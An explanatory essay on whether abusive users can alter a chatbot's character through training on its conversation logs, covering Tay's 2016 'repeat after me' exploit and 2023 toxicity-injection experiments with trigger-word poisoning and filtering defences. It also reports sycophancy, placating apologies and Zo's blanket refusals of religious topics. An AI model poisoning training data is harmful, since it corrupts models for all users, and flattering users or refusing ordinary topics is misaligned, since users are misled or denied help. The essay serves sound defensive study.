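# Can hostile or abusive users change an AI model's character through the conversations it is later trained on?

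## How a hostile conversation can reach a model's weights

Companies that run AI chatbots store users' conversations, and some train later versions on part of them. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training*, the company may train its chatbot Claude on a conversation if the user gives permission or submits a rating or, for some purposes, if the conversation is flagged for safety.

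People insult chatbots, threaten them, goad them and try to trick them, and chat logs include such conversations alongside requests for recipes and homework help. This raises the question of whether these users can change how the next version of the model treats everyone else.

A deployment log is the stored record of conversations between a released model and its users, including any ratings the users gave. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, including new conversations. A model's character is the full set of its dispositions. Hostile behavior covers insults, threats, harassment, goading and deliberate manipulation by a user, which differ enough that treating them as one category causes problems.

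Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations, most of them from a site where visitors compare chatbots. They used a list of word patterns for hostility aimed at the assistant, together with automatic moderation labels for toxic content. At least one of the two methods flagged 4.96% of user messages, but many of these were requests for sexual or hateful text. After correcting a narrower count for false alarms, they estimated that 0.90% of user messages mistreated the assistant, a figure that includes both insults and attempts to override the model's rules. Similarly, in *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user messages as toxic, and one classifier labelled 88.51% of the toxic ones as sexual. Visitors to a comparison site come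 partly to provoke the models, so the 0.90% figure does not apply to an ordinary assistant. Even a tenth of that rate would mean 90,000 such messages in every hundred million.

### Context, memory and weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains. The weights don't change during a conversation, and anything the model picks up about the person comes from context, meaning the text of the conversation so far.

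Abuse within a conversation can greatly change a model's behavior without changing its weights. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in five-turn conversations in which a user with a harmless request moved from frustration to sustained personal abuse. No model announced that it was quitting in the first three turns. At the fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 24 of 48 conversations and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four models never did. Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 but did visible work on the task in only 7. The experiment involved no training, so each model started every conversation from the same weights, with no trace of the abuse in the one before.

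An assistant that keeps notes about a user between sessions may seem to that user to change character, even though its weights stay the same. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three memory systems on conversations in which users voiced plausible misconceptions. They found up to 40% more sycophancy (telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth) than when the models had the conversation itself in context. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) traces one way this happens: an agent accepts something a user tells it, saves it as a note, and answers from that note in a later session, when the first conversation is no longer in context. Deleting the notes reverses the change, which affects only that user, whereas a change in the weights affects everyone who uses the new version.

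### What the training step takes from a conversation

For training that imitates text, the standard quantity is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives that token based on all the earlier text. The factor mₜ, usually called the mask, is 1 for tokens the model trains on and 0 for tokens it only reads. The tokens with a mask of 1 make up the training target.

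In an invented exchange, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a cold remedy. The model answers that this depends on what the remedy contains and suggests asking a pharmacist. The user replies, "You useless machine."

If each of those three words is one token and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.1, the insult adds about 11.5 to the loss (using natural logarithms) when the mask is set to 1. If training raises the middle probability to 0.01, the insult adds only 9.2, and the model is ten times as likely to produce "useless" at that point. When the mask is set to 0, the insult adds nothing to the loss, so making it more likely would not lower the loss. But if the model replies again, the insult is still part of the earlier text on which the probability of that reply depends.

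What the model learns from the exchange therefore depends on how the developer uses it. The developer can train the model to copy the user, train it to copy its own old replies, turn users' ratings into a score, or treat the user's next message as a judgment of the previous reply.

### Copying the user

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) describes dialog-based learning, in which developers periodically fine-tune a released chatbot on its own recent conversations. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Here the model is trained to produce the user's messages, and the bot's messages are only context. In the ibuprofen exchange, the mask is 1 on the insult and 0 on the answer, so the model learns to say "You useless machine" after cautious advice. This is the only route by which the model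 learns to produce the user's own abusive words, and Weeks and colleagues name Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, as a case of it.

One reason to train a bot on its users' messages is that training on its own may entrench its existing mistakes, which the users' messages don't contain. The method also suits conversations between equals, such as a chat about films, where what one person said next is a fair example of what a bot might say in the same place. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) cites a dialogue game called LIGHT, where models improved by copying the human players. It also explains that the method fails when the human always asks and the bot always answers, because the human's messages then contain no examples of answers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) adds that people give a bot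 instructions and do not want instructions back. Even if every user were courteous, an assistant that copied them would learn to ask whether ibuprofen is safe instead of answering the question.

Developers of assistants therefore usually exclude the user's messages from the training loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of training on open instruction data, computes the loss only on the tokens between the start of the assistant's turn and the start of the user's next one. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same, because the model should learn to respond to questions, not predict them.

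Excluding users' messages from the training loss is a convention, and there are arguments for loosening it. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave the user's prompt and the model's response adjustable weights in the loss, and fine-tuned 525 models at different settings. In 43 of 75 combinations of model, training set and benchmark, the best score came with some weight on the prompt. They used existing instruction datasets and measured usefulness, not manners. A developer who used this method on raw deployment logs would again be training the model on users' insults, though with less weight.

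### Copying the model's logged replies

If the loss is instead computed only on the cautious answer, training makes that answer more probable after that question. The insult comes later in the text, so it doesn't affect the loss, and the model learns the same thing it would have learned if the user had said thank you.

Abuse in the middle of a conversation is different because the model's reply to it becomes a training target. If the model responds to the insult by apologizing at length and declaring the combination safe, training on that reply teaches it to give way under abuse. If it snaps back, it learns to do that instead. Long conversations deserve particular attention. In those with at least twelve user messages, Zeng and colleagues found that affective hostility (mainly insults, threats and swearing) rose from 0.53% of messages at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth.

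Training therefore passes on the older model's conduct under abuse, and there is some evidence that this conduct was not always good. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from several chatbot services, reports a correlation of about 0.66 between toxicity in users' messages and toxicity in the model's replies across 101,989 ChatGPT conversations. Much of that may come from people asking for toxic text and getting it, which is a different failing from responding to abuse with hostility. Apologies are a subtler problem. In a small audited sample, Zeng and colleagues classed 56.6% of the assistants' genuine apologies as deflection only, meaning that the assistant apologized instead of fixing the problem. A model that copied those replies would learn to placate users rather than help them.

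Training on old replies can make a model worse even without abuse. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on logged ChatGPT replies as a check on their method. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the replies came from older and weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

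### Ratings as a reward

Reinforcement learning has the model write replies, gives each a score called a reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this procedure for ChatGPT and says the score depends partly on whether users like the replies. Nobody has rated the replies a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict how people would rate them. In 2022, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on satisfied-or-not labels, then fine-tuned their chatbot on the candidate replies that the reward model ranked highest.

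If the ibuprofen user clicks thumbs down, the cautious answer is counted as a bad one, which pushes the model toward less caution about medicines. Only the click counts, not the words "useless machine", so a courteous user's thumbs down would have the same effect and abuse without a click would have none. Hostility matters on this route only to the extent that it changes how people vote. One vote among millions should have very little effect, but a bias shared by many raters can have more, and so can a group that coordinates its votes. The shared bias need not be hostile. For example, OpenAI judged that thumbs data had probably amplified the flattery in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

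### The next message as evidence

Many users never click a feedback button but still react in words, and researchers have looked for ways to train on those reactions. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the model the user's follow-up as extra context, then train it to be less likely to produce the parts of its earlier reply that now look less probable. The method uses an insult only to evaluate the earlier reply and never trains the model to reproduce it.

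It is less clear what the insult is evidence of. If the user had written "just say yes or no", the model could work out which words to drop. "You useless machine" expresses displeasure without giving a reason, and the most likely inference is that the user disliked the hedging and the mention of the pharmacist. If so, the model learns the same thing it would from a thumbs-down, even though the user clicked nothing. The method has some protection against noise, since follow-ups unrelated to the reply produced almost no training signal. But an insult aimed at the reply is related to it, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones.

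Users' reactions are hard to learn from even when everyone means well. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried learning from the content of users' feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

The user's reaction can also be used to select which replies the model is trained to copy. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) fine-tuned small models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In one version, the judge was a separate model given only the simulated user's request and reaction. If the user responded to the cautious answer with "You useless machine", such a judge would presumably reject that answer. The model would then not be trained on it, which is milder than being trained against it. Politeness was the bigger hazard in the study.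 In customer-service tasks where the simulated customers could not see whether the job was done, 80% of the attempts the model was trained on were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

### Conditional and general shifts

If training on a log changes a model, the change may be a conditional shift, which appears only on certain inputs, such as rudeness only towards rude users, or a general one, which appears with everyone. Which is more likely probably depends on the route. Replies copied from abusive conversations always have abuse in their context, so a model could easily tie the behavior to that cue. A thumbs-down on careful medical advice has no such cue, so it could make the model less careful with any user.

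To tell a conditional shift from a general one, researchers need to test the same model on friendly and hostile inputs both before and after training, using fresh conversations with stored memory switched off. In a hypothetical example, the model is rude in 1% of its replies to friendly users and 3% of its replies to hostile ones before training. If the rates afterwards are 1% and 20%, the shift is conditional. If they are 15% and 20%, it is general, though stronger under abuse.

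Leaving out any of the four can mislead. Without the test before training, a model that ends a conversation with an abusive user may have done so before training too, since the experiment by Guey and colleagues shows that released models already differ widely in how they respond to abuse. Leaving out the hostile inputs is riskier still. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and then asked it questions in matched pairs. It gave no harmful answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but when the road trip became a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful. This model would have passed a test made up only of ordinary questions. The trigger was also broader than the training data, which contained recipes but no travel plans, so a test for the effects of abuse ought to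 include mild irritation as well as the kinds of insult found in the log.

Even four clean measurements show only that training changed the model. To attribute the change to hostile users, a developer would need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained on the same log without the hostile conversations. Comparing different companies' models by the abuse in their logs can't replace this test. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations with harassment varied more than thirteenfold between models, and that most of this variation was already present in users' opening messages, before the models had replied.

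## Tay, 2016: a chatbot that repeated its users

People who argue that abusive users can corrupt a chatbot usually cite Tay. Microsoft released it on March 23, 2016, on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, with the persona of a 19-year-old American woman. Within a day it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust. Microsoft never published how it trained Tay or whether it updated the bot after launch, so the view of Weeks and colleagues that Tay learned by copying its users is hard to confirm.

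### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day from tweets and message-board threads on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. For several hours they sent Tay whatever came to mind and were amused by the replies, but in Thomas's judgment the bot was not yet corrupted. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat what it was told after the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board.

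The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that Tay signed off shortly after midnight and that Microsoft was deleting the bot's most offensive tweets by morning. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first and last messages, or about a hundred a minute. Even if only one tweet in a thousand had been offensive, people would still have had nearly a hundred to screenshot.

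Microsoft's first two explanations differed somewhat. In one, quoted by The Verge, the company said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". In another, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which could happen without any learning. On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, published an apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He attributed the failure to a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and wrote that his team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not identify the oversight, and Thomas complained that Lee never acknowledged the "repeat after me" command in the post.

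Tay came back briefly on March 30. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft re-released it by accident during testing, and it tweeted about drugs and got stuck repeating itself. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) describes this as the release of a "patched" version that misbehaved as before. Microsoft then took Tay offline for good.

### Text that users dictated

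Most of what is known about Tay's worst tweets concerns users dictating them. A user wrote "repeat after me", Tay replied that it would try, the user sent a sentence, and Tay posted it. The user could then screenshot only the last message, which made the sentence look like Tay's own.

Davi Ottenheimer, who described this sequence in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, went through tens of thousands of Tay's messages and concluded that users had dictated almost all of the objectionable ones. He gave no exact count and acknowledged that the examples he posted were not a random sample. But The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and found that users had told it to repeat many of the nastiest ones.

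Thomas suspected that the command was left over from older software. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he pointed to ALICE, an open-source chatbot whose hand-written rules pair patterns in the user's message with set responses. Under one rule, ALICE repeats any text that follows "repeat this". The resemblance is suggestive at best, because ALICE responds to "repeat after me" by declining to play word games, and Thomas had never seen Tay's code.

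Repeating a sentence on command is different from learning, wherever the command came from, because it changes only the context. A bot that repeats whatever it is told may repeat a Nazi slogan in the evening without having changed since the morning. Learning would have to change something that carries over to new conversations, which in a bot like Tay could be stored phrases as well as weights.

Tay could in principle have both posted a dictated slogan and stored it for use with other people. Thomas first claimed that it did. He then looked for dictated text that had turned up again later, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update to the same post. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) nevertheless repeats the claim, describing Tay as having "learned" each phrase and added it to its vocabulary.

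### Answers to leading questions

Some of Tay's offensive tweets were replies to questions that invited them. Know Your Meme has a record of a user asking Tay whether the Holocaust happened. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer.

The public record of these tweets is mostly single questions and answers, often in screenshots that leave out the rest of the conversation. A bot that imitates online text might deny the Holocaust within minutes of its launch, because people who ask online whether the Holocaust happened are often deniers looking for agreement. We would need Tay's answers to the same question from before the abuse began to show that the day's abuse made a denial more likely, and nobody has published any.

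Microsoft had evidently foreseen some of this. Thomas found what looked like a fixed response to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Fixed responses work only for the topics developers think of, and a user can look for one they missed without changing anything in the bot.

### Replies that looked learned

A smaller group of tweets is harder to explain. In the best-known case, a user asked during an unremarkable conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". An IEEE Spectrum article that the AI Incident Database reprints gives this as an example of Tay internalizing the trolls' language and repeating it unprompted.

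The Gervais reply could have had another source. Thomas thought it looked like an ordinary machine-made sentence, drawn from a large body of text in which Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism often appear together. If so, the material could have been in Tay before any troll wrote to it. Stephen Merity made a similar argument about Tay's replies in general in *TayAndYou*, a post on his blog, Smerity. He showed that one apparently witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and wrote that most of the replies that drew attention, offensive or clever, were nearly exact repeats of older text. He thought it entirely possible that Tay did no learning at all after launch. Merity's few examples don't settle where the Gervais reply came from, but they do show that Tay could repeat people's words without users having sent it those words that day.

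Tay also contradicted itself. The Verge found that it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also tweeted "i love feminism now". It called Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, a hero in one tweet and denied that she was a real woman in another, and users had dictated neither remark. If abuse had given Tay a lasting hostility to women or transgender people, its tweets should have leaned one way. A system that assembled or retrieved strangers' remarks according to the wording of each message would produce contradictory tweets like these. The Verge did not give the order of the tweets, though, so Tay's views could still have shifted over the course of the day.

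### Did users teach Tay to be racist?

The argument that users' conversations changed Tay relies heavily on Microsoft's own descriptions. In the launch text, quoted in Ftrain's *Meet Tay*, Microsoft promised that Tay would get "smarter" the more people chatted with it, so that the experience could be "more personalized for you". Personalization suggests that Tay remembered things about individual users, which would not change how it treated anyone else. A spokeswoman also said that whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", according to a news report that Ottenheimer quotes. This could mean that Microsoft planned to study the logs or train on them later.

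The most specific statement came three years later, in a table of attacks on machine-learning systems in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019). Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that abuse tainted Tay's future conversations because a fraction of past ones "were used to train the system via feedback". Two of the five authors worked at Microsoft, which gives the statement some weight. But the only source they cited was Lee's post, and they did not explain whether "feedback" meant users' words, some kind of rating, or something else. They also did not say whether any of this training happened during the 16 hours.

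In a Wired article reprinted in the AI Incident Database, an outside expert named Mortensen also made an indirect argument, that a bot meant to discuss current events had to pick up new material as it went along. That seems right, but Tay could have done this by searching recent tweets, without any change to its weights. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, wrote that it was a kind of search engine, but nobody has confirmed this.

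The common claim that users "taught" Tay to be racist therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Users dictated many of the worst tweets, and nearly all of them if Ottenheimer is right. Leading questions and bad data from before launch could explain the rest. Tay may also have learned from that day's users, but we don't need to assume so to explain any of the well-known tweets. The episode is much better evidence that hostile users will quickly find and share a weakness in a public bot than that their conversations can change its dispositions.

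Security writers have mostly kept the simpler story that Tay learned from its users' abuse. The 2026 edition of a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American research organization, states that Tay internalized the abuse and repeated it to innocent users. A later security guide from Microsoft gives Tay as an early example of data poisoning, which means deliberately placing examples or ratings in training data to change the trained model, but the attack it describes is users forcing Tay to repeat them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of how organizations protect AI systems, suggests that they worry about poisoning partly because of Tay's "cultural significance". Testing whether training on abusive users' words has the effect attributed to Tay requires controlled experiments, such as those Weeks and colleagues ran in 2023.

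### Bots that learned, and bots that refused

There is better evidence that a much smaller bot learned from its users. In 2014, Anthony Garvan built Bot or Not?, a game in which players chatted with a partner and guessed whether it was a person or a program. The program reused phrases from earlier players. After the game became popular on Reddit, Garvan tried it himself, typed "Hi!", and got a racial slur in reply. According to a Washington Post article that NDTV republished, he went through the players' comments and found that "a handful of people" had flooded the bot with racist messages.

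In this case the harmful reply came in a new conversation, after a harmless greeting, and the person who built the bot knew how it stored what players wrote. The record on Tay contains neither a reply like that nor an account from someone who knew how Tay stored what users wrote. Garvan largely fixed the problem by removing the slurs and adding a mild taunt for players who tried to put them back. A bot that stores phrases is easier to repair than a language model, whose weights contain no list of phrases to delete.

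Thomas quotes a similar story from a developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after it went live. The developer used the logs to trace this to one especially vitriolic person, and left the bot running to see what would happen. Some months later, after it had learned more words from other people, it was noticeably less racist but still had lapses. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a single user can dominate what a bot learns when it has little other material, and that later conversations may dilute the effect without removing it.

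Developers can also control what a bot keeps from its conversations. In Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, the head of Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, said its bots could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything they kept for use with all users. She also said that 4chan users had organized several failed attempts to corrupt the company's bot Mitsuku.

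Microsoft had run a popular chatbot called XiaoIce in China since 2014, and Tay was an attempt to repeat that success in America. Lee's apology contrasted the two, and Motherboard took him to mean that XiaoIce had never received the kind of abuse that Tay did. This is the company's own account, and it fits either explanation of Tay's failure, because XiaoIce may have had few abusive messages to learn from or few users looking for a command to exploit.

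Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, later in 2016 and programmed it to avoid politics and religion. In 2017 Zo still told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". According to Entrepreneur, Microsoft reported no organized attempt to corrupt the chatbot this time, so a chatbot can evidently produce such remarks without a coordinated campaign.

More often Zo was too cautious. When the Quartz writer told it "I get bullied sometimes", it replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", it replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but responded warmly when the writer mentioned going to church. The writer noticed that nearly all the forbidden subjects matched the ones trolls had used against Tay. If those attacks were the reason for the rules, hostile users led Microsoft's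 engineers to change how its next chatbot treated everyone. Microsoft told Quartz that Zo also learned from its conversations, which numbered more than 100 million, but its replies to flagged words hardly changed in more than a year. Some softened shortly after Quartz asked the company for comment.

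## Toxicity injection, 2023: training a chatbot on abusive users' words

Weeks and colleagues ran a controlled test, which Tay's history lacks. They added abusive users to a chatbot's conversations at known rates and trained the bot on what all the users had said. Then they measured how often it gave toxic replies to friendly and to hostile messages. They define "toxic" as any language harmful to a user, from swearing to threats. The bots learned from the abuse, but when there was little of it, they learned to give toxic replies almost exclusively to hostile messages.

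### Where the method came from

Weeks and colleagues took dialog-based learning, in which a bot learns to copy its users, from a chatbot described in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019). A bot has most of its conversations after release, and its users' messages are natural text that costs little to collect and covers the subjects people bring to it.

The 2019 bot estimated how satisfied the user was from the conversation, including the user's latest message. That message became an example to copy only if the estimate was high enough. Otherwise, the bot apologized and asked what it should have said. It would probably have treated "You useless machine" as a sign of dissatisfaction, and so would not have learned to say it.

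The design was also vulnerable to trolls, who could have answered the bot's question with more abuse. The answers went into training unchecked, and the best-performing version used the same weights to predict those answers and to chat. Hancock and colleagues paid their participants and told them to chat naturally, so they had little reason to worry about this.

Weeks and colleagues left out the satisfaction check because their bots maintained their conversational quality without it. Their results therefore apply to a developer who trains a chatbot on the words of all users, whether satisfied or not, which is riskier than the original design.

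### The experiment

The smaller of the two bots, DD-BART, had 140 million weights. Weeks and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the language model BART on about 13,000 everyday dialogues from websites for English learners. The larger bot was a version of Facebook's BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which Facebook had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, personality, knowledge and an engaging manner.

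Paying people to abuse chatbots on this scale would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so other chatbots played the users. They held 24,000 ten-turn conversations with each bot. Every conversation opened with a line from PersonaChat, a collection of friendly conversations between strangers. This produced 120,000 user messages for the bot to imitate, each with the three turns before it as context. For every condition, Weeks and colleagues trained five copies of the bot on random halves of these messages and averaged the results.

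The injection rate, the share of conversations containing at least one planted toxic message, ranged from 0% to 40%. In those conversations, every message from the hostile user was toxic. At a 1% rate, each copy of the bot therefore trained on at most about 600 toxic messages out of 60,000. The toxic messages came from one of three sources: abusive tweets picked at random, a chatbot trained on toxic Reddit comments, or a general language model prompted to be rude.

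After training, each copy replied to 1,000 clean inputs from PersonaChat and 1,000 toxic ones from Reddit, and an automatic classifier checked the replies for toxicity. The comparison copies, trained at a 0% injection rate, gave toxic replies to fewer than 1% of the toxic inputs. Some other models answer toxic prompts with toxic text even without training on abusive users. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the base versions of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, often did this, while the versions trained to follow instructions did it much less.

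The true rates are probably higher than the reported ones, because the classifier missed about a third of the toxic comments in a test on Wikipedia comments. But Weeks and colleagues wanted to provoke the bots as much as possible, so they took the toxic inputs from Reddit threads in which a person had already given a toxic reply. Milder hostility would probably produce lower rates.

### Hostility in return for hostility

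The table shows the percentage of replies that were toxic, using whichever of the three sources of abuse had the largest effect.

| Injection rate | DD-BART, clean inputs | DD-BART, toxic inputs | BlenderBot, clean inputs | BlenderBot, toxic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 13.8 | 0.2 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 37.8 | 2.7 | 31.8 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 60.5 | 7.6 | 43.2 |
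| 40% | 35.4 | 66.5 | 8.7 | 45.6 |

At an injection rate of 1%, the change was almost entirely conditional on hostile input. Friendly users would get a toxic reply to at most two in a thousand messages, while hostile users would get one to about one in seven messages from DD-BART and one in twenty from BlenderBot. With more abuse in the training data, DD-BART became toxic to friendly users too. When the abuse came from the Reddit-trained chatbot, a toxic message was 80 times as likely as a clean one to get a toxic reply at the 1% rate, but less than twice as likely at 40%.

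Much of this pattern follows from where the abuse appears in the training data. Suppose a hostile user sends all five of the user messages in a conversation. The first follows a clean context, but the other four follow contexts that already contain abuse. Friendly users' messages all follow clean contexts. If r is the injection rate, the share of clean contexts that are followed by a toxic message is

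r / (5 − 4r)

This comes to 0.2% at an injection rate of 1%, 2.2% at 10% and 7.9% at 30%. BlenderBot's highest rates on clean inputs were 0.2%, 2.7% and 7.6%, so it roughly reproduced the proportions in its training data. DD-BART far exceeded them at 30%. But contexts that already contained abuse were always followed by more abuse, even at the lowest injection rate. The count is rough, but it explains why so few hostile conversations could teach the bots to retaliate yet barely affect how they treated friendly users.

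The source of the abuse also made a large difference. At a 30% injection rate, random tweets led DD-BART to give toxic replies to 38.2% of toxic inputs but only 1.5% of clean ones. With the Reddit-trained chatbot's messages, the rate for clean inputs was 22.0%. Weeks and colleagues think abuse that fits the conversation is easier to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted language model also responded to the conversation, yet with its messages the rate for clean inputs was only 2.0%. Another reason may be that the Reddit-trained chatbot and DD-BART were both built from BART, which might have made the chatbot's messages easy for DD-BART to predict.

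An attacker can also choose what triggers the toxic replies. Weeks and colleagues planted conversations in which abuse followed a particular word. At a 10% injection rate, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.8% of otherwise friendly messages containing the word and to 1.3% of those without it. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to only 6.5% of messages with the word, but more repetitive abuse raised this to 70.6%.

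For planted triggers of this kind, the number of bad documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A 1% injection rate is therefore not a safe limit against someone who plants triggers.

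### Did empathy training protect BlenderBot?

At high injection rates, BlenderBot's replies to clean inputs were much less toxic than DD-BART's. Weeks and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on empathetic and engaging conversations protected it. This is plausible, since a bot that is already strongly inclined to be friendly should need more bad examples to become toxic.

However, the two bots differed in other ways. BlenderBot was nearly three times as large and talked to different simulated users. Weeks and colleagues trained both bots on their data six times, but adjusted DD-BART's weights after every 8 examples and BlenderBot's after every 128. DD-BART therefore got about 45,000 adjustments and BlenderBot 2,800, although the learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment, was seven times higher for BlenderBot. To isolate the effect of empathy training, they would have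 had to train two copies of the same bot under the same settings, one with the empathetic conversations and one without.

BlenderBot's advantage was also less consistent on toxic inputs than on friendly ones. When the abuse came from the prompted language model at a 30% injection rate, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 43.2% of toxic inputs, compared with 31.3% for DD-BART.

### Removing or labelling the abuse

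The simplest defense is to delete toxic messages before training. Weeks and colleagues tested this with abuse generated by the Reddit-trained chatbot, at a 30% injection rate. Filtering cut the rate of toxic replies to toxic inputs from 60.5% to 5.9% in DD-BART and from 40.1% to 2.2% in BlenderBot. On clean inputs, the rate fell to zero in both bots.

These figures make the filter look more effective than it is. Weeks and colleagues had used the same classifier to choose the Reddit comments that trained the abusive chatbot and to pick out that chatbot's most toxic messages. They then used it both to filter messages and to judge the results. It caught about 96% of the planted messages, compared with two thirds of the toxic comments from Wikipedia. If the bots learned from abuse that the classifier had missed, it could also miss the toxic replies that resulted.

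Google's moderation tool, Perspective, is a more independent check. With it as the filter, the bots still gave toxic replies to about 11% of toxic inputs. Even that result required a stricter setting than the recommended one, because at the recommended setting Perspective caught only 17% of the toxic messages. A filter trained on insults alone caught 70% of the planted messages in DD-BART's data and 60% in BlenderBot's. Disguised abuse got past the filters more often.

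Even with good filtering, a bot can remain somewhat toxic because it needs so few examples to learn to retaliate. If a filter removes 96% of the abuse from a log in which 30% of messages are toxic, a little under 2% of the remaining messages are still toxic. The table shows that even 1% is enough to make a bot noticeably more hostile to hostile users.

As an alternative to deleting abusive messages, Weeks and colleagues tried keeping every message, labelling each as toxic or clean in training, and then asking the bot for clean replies. This worked about as well as deletion. DD-BART gave toxic replies to 6.6% of toxic inputs, and BlenderBot to 2.1%. A model can evidently learn to predict abusive text without speaking that way by default, if something in the context marks the text as abusive.

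Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, got a similar result with plain instructions and a larger model. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 real Reddit replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic. In some runs, they added a request for a mean or harassing response to each training prompt. These models scored lower for harassment on later prompts without the request, probably because they had learned to associate meanness with being asked for it. Four of the five wordings of the request worked better than the comparison method, which added a safety instruction only after training. The fifth, which asked for a response that would trigger a moderation tool, did not work, so a developer could not rely on an untested wording.

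Weeks and colleagues filtered messages one at a time, regardless of who sent them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had already tested filters that used each user's whole record. They trained a safety classifier, not a chatbot, on examples labelled by a simulated crowd, half of whom were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier got 31% of test messages wrong with no protection, 19% when they removed suspicious examples one by one, and 12% when they also considered the user's record. The same method raised the error rate from 21% to 28% when the trolls sent only subtle abuse and labelled all of it safe. Checking users' records thus helps against careless or inconsistent trolls but can fail against more methodical ones.

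### From simulated trolls to real users

The simulated trolls were more consistently abusive than most angry people. A real user may swear at a bot once, after a bad answer, and then return to the task. The insult then follows messages without abuse, and the user's next polite message follows the insult. Training on such a conversation would teach the bot less about retaliating and might even teach it to stay calm under abuse.

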